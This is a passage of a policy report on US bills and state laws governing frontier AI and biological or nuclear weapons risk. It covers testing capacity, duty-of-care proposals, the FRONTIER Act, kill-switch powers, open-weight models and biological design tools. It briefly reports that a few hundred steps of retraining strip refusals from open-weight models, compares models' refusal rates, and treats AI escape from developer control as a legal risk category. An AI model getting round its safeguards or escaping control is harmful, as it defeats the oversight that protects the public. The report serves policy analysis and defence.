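Testing whether a model will reveal how a nuclear weapon works takes both knowledge of weapons and skill at getting models to reveal information. The national laboratories have the weapons knowledge, and Maloy argues that they already employ the world's leading nuclear security experts. But people with both skills and a clearance are scarce, and AI companies can pay them more. The laboratories also have other work for their AI specialists. ExchangeMonitor reports that the White House plans to put $5 billion into the Genesis Mission, which uses AI for science at agencies including the Energy Department and the NNSA.

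The testers could receive three or four new models a month if each of the five companies that Deseret News names matched Anthropic's pace. Anthropic published system cards for seven models or pairs of models between November 2025 and September 2026. CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for about 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for computers or laboratory work.

S. 2938 would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up its program but doesn't authorize any money for it. Romney's bill allowed 180 days and dealt with staffing more carefully. It would have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay, and would have required expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Eight agencies, including the NNSA, would each have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

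Private testers could do some of the work. Gottheimer thinks they can help developers assess their models but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends would be better suited to classified work because they already have secure facilities and technical staff.

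## Bills that put duties on AI developers

Under most of the testing bills, testing would end with a report, and the developer could then release the model whatever the results. Other proposals would require developers to guard against catastrophes, and most of these would also let the government stop a dangerous model. In September 2026, three senators seemed close to introducing a bill of this second kind.

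### The Senate negotiations

The senators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Cruz wrote on X that they were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Their bill would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was meeting this duty and send government auditors to test its products. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also stop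 states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. These details come from aides and lobbyists describing an unfinished draft and may have changed.

In ordinary negligence law, a duty of care usually matters after someone has been hurt and sues. For a pandemic, it makes more sense to let Commerce ask for proof beforehand. But Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable", and the duty means little until that is defined. One option is to compare each developer with the rest of the industry, though that would let the leading companies set their own standard. Courts have rejected that approach before. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because his tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them.

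Stan says the main dispute is over who runs the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, who could in principle ask classified questions about nuclear weapons that a private company can't.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In late November Cruz was talking about finding common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The senators don't appear to have introduced a text by early December.

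### The state laws

While Congress negotiated, three states passed laws of their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, supplied much of the wording that federal bills now use. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

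- by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

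New York's legislature first set the RAISE Act's harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the definition close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither New York's nor California's law appears to let officials stop a release. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers at DLA Piper saw the influence of all three states' laws on the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

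### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the most detailed federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. The bill sorts developers by size (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

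A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual outside audit. Once revenue passed $5 billion and spending reached $10 billion, the company would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by Commerce. This verifier would assess at least every six months whether the company's precautions were adequate.

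The bill treats precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits, and the worst biological attack it could assist would cost $10 trillion. The model would fail if the chance of that attack were 1%, an expected loss of $100 billion, but pass if it were 0.1%, an expected loss of $10 billion. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. Active Site's laboratory trial couldn't even establish whether models made novices more or less likely to finish.

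The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk follows the one in California's SB 53, with one change that matters for biology. SB 53 refers to "expert-level" help with a weapon, while the FRONTIER Act refers to "assistance that is not publicly available". Both exclude information that people can get in much the same form elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues' trial suggested that much of a model's value to a novice lies in finding and recognising the right source. A developer could argue that such help doesn't count under the federal bill, because every paper was public. Officials could reply, probably correctly, that advice on fixing one person's failed experiment isn't publicly available anywhere. Congress could avoid the argument by keeping California's wording.

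The bill also covers nuclear weapons, but most private verifiers couldn't mark a model's answers without access to Restricted Data. They may subcontract to organisations with specialised expertise, which might let a national laboratory mark the answers.

A developer that broke the rules on reporting, access or verification could be fined up to $1 million a day, but rejecting the verifier's advice isn't a listed violation. The company would have to describe its response to the advice within 14 days, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether it was adequate. If the response was poor, the company could apparently carry on unless it had broken its own framework or the danger was serious enough for an emergency order. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close such gaps before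 a catastrophe is imminent. This seems the most useful change Congress could make to the bill, since biological risks build up over months without visible signs.

### Other proposals

In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, based on a framework it had published in June. The framework applies to a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but no other federal agency could suspend it.

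The draft is better evidence that an AI company would accept binding rules than the industry's support for DNA screening requirements, which would apply to other companies. The draft would also protect Anthropic from some kinds of government action. Earlier in 2026 the administration made the company suspend access to a model. Under the draft, officials would have to persuade a judge before doing that.

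According to Baker Botts, the draft allows a model to be halted only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control, not over a nuclear weapon. Anthropic may think that the Atomic Energy Act and controls on fissile material already deal with nuclear weapons, and its recent system cards set no nuclear threshold either. If a model revealed nuclear secrets, the Attorney General could still seek an injunction under the act, unless the draft's ban on suspensions by other agencies prevented it. Congress should at least clarify whether the ban would block such an injunction.

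Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, announced a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The threat of lawsuits can make developers more careful without a new regulator, but even a very large company could pay only a fraction of the cost of a pandemic.

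Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill would include a power to stop a model, which *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls "targeted emergency authority". The ATOMIC Act on nuclear testing, which Jacobs and Maloy also sponsor, has no such power. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text of the new bill.

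The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). For a company that only just met the bill's revenue test, 25 days of penalties at that rate would equal a year's revenue from the system.

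The act would be better suited to a model that is out of control than to one that gives dangerous advice. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so a test showing that a model could help with a virus apparently wouldn't count. A shutdown also can't delete answers that an attacker has already saved.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Which harms count | Who checks | Who can stop a model, and on what proof | State law |
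|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate talks | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear threats | Commerce, with government auditors | The government, if it judges a model unsafe; the role of the courts was unsettled | States lose power to enforce some of their own laws |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, through weapons help, uncontrolled conduct or escape | Outside auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Commerce Secretary, on a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | No "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits or incident reports |
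| Anthropic draft | The largest developers | The same numbers, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request, on proof of a foreseeable, near-term risk | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| SAFE AI outline | Developers of frontier models | Threats to public safety and national security | Outside reviewers, with government oversight | The government, for a "serious and immediate danger" | States may set stricter rules |
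| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earn at least $500 million a year | "Covered incidents" outside testing | DHS, using company reports | DHS, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | No reported change |

### Two attacks and the threshold

The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is high. The two best-known biological attacks in the United States illustrate this if we assume that a frontier model had helped with each, though both happened long before chatbots.

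The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether an attack like the one in The Dalles, Oregon, in 1984 would meet its threshold of 51 people. Members of a religious commune contaminated salad bars there with salmonella, which made 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital but killed nobody. The attack falls six people short if a serious injury is one that needs hospital treatment, but meets the threshold if every case of food poisoning counts.

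The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill, less than half the number the bill requires, so they would count only because of their cost. One FBI estimate put the damage above $1 billion, but the bill counts only "damage to, or loss of, property", which may exclude some of that sum, such as the cost of medical care. The attacker mailed the letters in two batches about three weeks apart, so a lawyer could dispute whether they were a single incident.

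Officials deciding whether to stop a model would consider what a future attack could do, so they wouldn't need to wait for 51 casualties. A contagious human virus or a nuclear explosion in a city would plainly meet the threshold. Toxins might not, because the National Academies expected any harm from AI-redesigned toxins to stay local. The threshold could therefore exclude the kind of biological harm that AI tools were best able to assist in 2025.

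The FRONTIER Act counts a weapons case as a "critical safety incident" only when a catastrophic risk has led to harm. If the FBI arrested someone who had used a chatbot to plan an attack, and no harm had occurred, the developer might not have to report it. Foiled plots are among the best evidence regulators could get about how models help attackers. A high threshold is reasonable for shutting down a product that millions of people use, but it is harder to justify for incident reports, which place little burden on developers. Congress could require developers to report foiled plots without lowering the threshold for emergency orders.

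### Finding an imminent risk before an attack

A licensed verifier might find that a new model, once a user gets past its safeguards, reliably helps trained biologists make a dangerous virus. If nobody knows of any plot, it is unclear whether the risk is imminent.

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, even if the attack is months away. The Supreme Court interpreted environmental law similarly in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land, when it said that a danger is imminent if the threat is present now, even though people may not feel its effects until later. On that reading, the model in the example meets the definition as soon as the public can use it.

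The Commerce Secretary would still have to explain the finding in writing, with a technical assessment if the department had published relevant methods. An order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, so any challenge would come afterwards. The Secretary could issue a narrow order, for example one restricting the model's biology answers to vetted laboratories. That would be easier to defend in court and would let everyone else keep using the model.

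Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to convince a judge first, and the "near-term" requirement could make that difficult. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 1% to about 3%. That is a terrible increase if the weapon could start a pandemic, but the most likely outcome in any year is still that nobody succeeds. Judges usually require a higher probability. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that someone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Commerce would probably lose on these figures unless the statute told judges to weigh the size of the harm as well as its probability.

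A power to stop models is mainly useful when officials know about a dangerous capability but don't know who might use it. Evidence of a particular attacker would make it much easier to justify using the power, but police could then arrest that person under the biological weapons statute, so a standard that required a known plot would make the power largely redundant.

Developers have reason to worry about a broad reading of "present" risk. If the term covers any dangerous capability, a commerce secretary could use an emergency order to punish a company the White House disliked, and the company might lose weeks of sales before a court could rule. A hearing within a few days of a provisional order would address most of that concern without requiring officials to wait for a judge before acting.

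### National rules or stricter state rules

The larger political dispute is over what happens to the state laws. Developers want one set of national rules. They argue that complying with dozens of different audits and reporting deadlines would take up safety staff's time without making models safer. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors make the same argument in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years.

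Public Citizen, a consumer group, called that draft a "disastrous proposal". Its policy counsel J.B. Branch told Gizmodo that Congress was taking away the states' tools and relying on federal oversight systems "that do not yet exist". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

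The objection about timing is strong. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have 180 days to write the first rules, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. The largest developers wouldn't need a verifier until up to a year after Commerce had licensed one with the capacity to take them on. If state laws stopped applying on the day the president signed the bill, developers could have fewer duties for a year or more. Congress could avoid this by keeping state rules in force until the federal ones took effect.

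For biological and nuclear risk, replacing SB 53 with the FRONTIER Act would probably be an improvement once the rules were in operation. The definitions are nearly the same, and the federal bill adds verifiers and a power to stop a model. It would also let state attorneys general who opted in sue developers for penalties, so enforcement wouldn't depend entirely on the president's appointees. But states couldn't add requirements of their own, which would become a problem later if AI models improved quickly and Congress was slow to respond. Commerce could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, even if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

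Trahan has since changed her position. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that her office had said the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized". On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that it would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

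A federal minimum would let California require more testing or faster reports. Developers would not get the single standard they want, though many would probably follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. Lieu also wants a federal minimum and has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. He becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, so full preemption now looks much less likely in the House.

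### President Trump's view

President Trump said in September that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. He also called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That remark did not address people using AI to make weapons, a risk his administration has cited in its export rules.

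His argument about existing powers is right about attackers. Making a biological weapon, or possessing plutonium without authority, is already a serious crime, and a new law on AI developers would add little to the punishment. The argument is much weaker for a developer that doesn't know what its users are doing, because the main criminal laws require knowledge or intent. No existing federal statute requires a developer to test, before release, whether a model can help with biological weapons.

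The administration's alternative is the accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September. Its internal and external audits resemble some of what the FRONTIER Act would require, and a company could start them without waiting for regulations. The accord may have some indirect legal force, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about their practices. But a company could end its obligations by openly leaving the accord, and developers that never signed it aren't bound by it.

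### The next Congress

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and that a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

Democrats will set the agenda after that. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, promised "comprehensive legislation", though the party hasn't agreed whether a special committee should write it. Some Republicans are interested too. Moran co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, and Cruz says he wants a deal on catastrophic risk. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

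A deal would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain. Biological and nuclear weapons may be the easiest subject to start with, because members of Congress who disagree about jobs, data centres and superintelligence can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone make either. Until Congress acts, the main binding rules on how developers manage these risks will be the state laws, including New York's, which takes effect two days before the current federal bills lapse.

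## Models that developer rules would miss

The state laws and the main federal bills apply mostly to companies that put large amounts of money or computing power into AI. Someone planning an attack could avoid those companies' products by downloading an open-weight model, perhaps a Chinese one, or using a biological design tool from a university laboratory.

### After the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users or cut them off. People can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of retraining or fewer, a small amount by the standards of AI development, have consistently undone the protections that developers add at the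 end of training.

An American company above the thresholds would apparently have the same duties under the FRONTIER Act whether or not it published its weights. The Commerce Secretary could order the developer to stop offering a dangerous model, but the order wouldn't delete copies that others had already downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same problem, because a company can shut down only the copies it runs itself. A duty therefore has to apply before publication to work. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, would partly achieve this by banning developers from publishing a covered system's weights unless they join the bill's testing program, but they could still publish after a bad result.

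The thresholds may also miss some American open-weight developers. The start-up Reflection AI describes a 501-billion-parameter model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By the usual rule of thumb, the first stage of Beam's training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in most of the bills. Four more weeks of training on about 10,500 advanced chips would add substantially to this, so it is unclear whether the total exceeds the threshold.

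### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. CAISI put the lag at about eight months for China's DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. This might explain some of the difference between the two estimates, since CAISI included private tests.

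Even the longer estimate is concerning. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025 and labeled "High" for biological and chemical risk. Eight months after GPT-5's release, anyone could download a model of similar general ability and run it without OpenAI's monitoring.

Skill in biology is different from general ability, and nobody seems to publish regular estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology. A rough estimate is possible because Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on tests that SecureBio had also given to OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. The human scores in the last column are higher than a typical expert's.

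| Test | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% | 33% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 61% (Beam) | 64.7% | 31% |
| Rare, advanced biology | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% | 14% |

The test settings differed, and possibly the test versions, so a gap of a few points means little. Open models seem to have caught up with closed ones on ordinary laboratory knowledge but not on the most specialised questions. On the advanced test, SecureBio reports that GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, scored 56.2% on the questions it agreed to answer. Kimi K3, released seven months later, scored lower. All 13 open models beat the human reference on the pathogen test, although high scores on such tests did not lead to much laboratory success for novices in 2025.

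### Leaving the material out of the training data

Developers could also try to keep a language model from learning dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents with a keyword list, and in one version a small classifier rechecked some of them before removal. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents.

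The filtered models did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology and no worse in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of scientific text. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as protections added later. It used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

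None of the defences withstood the strongest attack the researchers tried, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool gives it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model adds little in such cases, because a person could use the search tool directly. This argument is less convincing for novices, who did badly in Zhang and colleagues' trial when they had only the internet.

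It is also uncertain how well data filtering works in the largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which filtering suppressed the unwanted ability more as models grew, but the largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, about a hundredth of Beam's total. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering out a whole scientific field lasts better than filtering out a niche topic. Developers may therefore have to give up a lot of useful biology knowledge to get durable protection. The paper leaves open whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless text.

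Reflection AI filtered Beam's training data for material such as personal information and sexual content, and says that filters aimed at particular harms will come later. Congress could require such filters, but a law that prescribed one method would soon be out of date. It would be better to require developers, before publishing a model, to test what it can do after deliberate retraining. OpenAI ran such a test in August 2025 for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on troubleshooting questions relevant to biological risk.

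### Chinese developers

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested.

Z.ai would fall below many of the legal thresholds even if it were in California. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, about a fifth of the level at which SB 53 requires a published safety framework. Revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that rate it would pass $500 million in 2028. The compute threshold in the American bills would also do little to cover such models. Epoch AI estimates that three Chinese models released between December 2025 and January 2026, including one from Z.ai, each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train, at most 6% of that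 threshold.

The larger problem, which lower thresholds wouldn't solve, is enforcing the rules against foreign developers. Congress can regulate a foreign company's dealings with Americans, as the DNA screening bill S. 3741 would. But a Chinese developer can post a model online without having an American office or customer, and a US court would struggle to collect a fine from it.

American intermediaries are easier to regulate. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, an American site, and Congress could require such sites and cloud companies to remove a particular model. This would stop casual users, but a determined one could get the file from a foreign site or from someone who already had it. Commerce can also restrict technology from foreign adversaries, and it used this power in 2024 to ban the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky. The power rests on an emergency-powers law that exempts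 "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. A developer could argue that published weights are informational materials too.

Chip controls apply earlier than developer rules, but training these models takes only small amounts of computing power. Kimi K2.5 is the largest of the three by Epoch AI's estimates. A Chinese company that rented computing power just below the November 2026 rule's limit could train it in about seven months at typical efficiency.

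The remaining options depend on Chinese cooperation. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that governments can test a foreign model between its release and the publication of its weights. However, the assessment covered only hacking, and neither body could have delayed the release of the weights.

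In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. They don't appear to have announced any limits on open-weight releases. The channel would be most useful after something had gone wrong, whereas an agreement to test models for biological risks before publishing them could prevent harm. China has reason to want such an agreement, since a pandemic started with a Chinese model's help would also kill people in China.

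### Biological design tools

Most design tools fall outside the developer bills for several reasons. The FRONTIER Act covers general-purpose models, which a protein design program isn't. A university has no AI revenue to count. Even a large tool such as Evo 2 took far less computing power to train than the bills' thresholds. The federal rules on research funding, DNA screening and exports also mostly don't restrict published tools. The uncovered tools include some of the riskiest, most of which were fully open when RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed them.

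Lowering the general compute threshold would be a poor solution. A limit low enough to cover Evo 2 would also cover all three Chinese language models in Epoch AI's estimates, along with many harmless systems, and would still miss smaller protein tools. President Biden's 2023 order instead set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 exceeded that about twentyfold, but the order lapsed before the threshold could make a difference. A new version could also consider a tool's training data and what it can predict, because a small model trained on certain experimental data might be more dangerous than a large one.

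Bloomfield, Pannu and others propose restricting a narrow band of biological data. Federal agencies could begin without a new statute by making safe storage and vetted access a condition of grants for experiments that link viral genes to traits such as transmissibility. Grant conditions would be easier to enforce than a rule on tools, because fewer laboratories run such experiments than download software, but they wouldn't cover privately financed experiments.

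Congress has so far paid more attention to making biological data useful than to restricting access to it. S. 4069 would have NIST set standards for making certain biological datasets ready for AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sponsors could add a requirement to label the few datasets that need restricted access. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether language models refuse the right biology questions, already sorts biological information by risk and recommends different levels of access. NIST could adapt that approach to datasets.

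Managed access to biological design tools is spreading for commercial reasons. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of companies that offer biological design through websites while keeping their weights and data private. NTI also expects data shortages to widen the gap between open and proprietary tools. If that happens, the most capable tools may increasingly sit on company servers, where companies can vet and monitor users. But outsiders would know less about what those tools can do, and no federal rule requires the companies to check their customers. A funding condition could make universities use managed access for their riskiest tools too.

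### Whether to restrict publication

The federal government favours open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them and let developers decide how to release their models. No later federal rule appears to have changed that.

Openness has safety benefits. Reflection AI argues that outsiders can inspect an open model, find its weaknesses and help to fix them. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers without asking Z.ai, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models for other researchers to study. American restrictions could also push users towards Chinese models that refuse less. Refusals can be removed from open models, but they still stop people who lack the skill or patience to do that. On BioTIER's high-risk questions, the American models Muse Glimmer, Beam and gpt-oss-120b refused 77%, 65% and 61%. None of the other ten models refused more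 than 36%, though at least one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, is also American.

The evidence of harm is also weak, since the only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices. But if a government waits for better evidence and that evidence shows harm, it can still restrict access to a closed model but can't undo the release of an open one.

Developers often deal with this by asking whether a new model adds to the risk from models already available. Reflection AI used that test for Beam, and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly concludes that open release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. The test is sensible for a single release, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. Over several releases, though, each developer can justify its model by comparing it with the last one released,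 while the total risk keeps growing.

Such a comparison may rest on very little evidence, as in Reflection AI's own trial. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, mostly because one Kimi user scored 56. The company concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't show that, because it had no group working without a model and was too small. Even if Beam enabled one novice in ten to do as well as that Kimi user, there would be about a 35% chance that a group of ten included no such novice.
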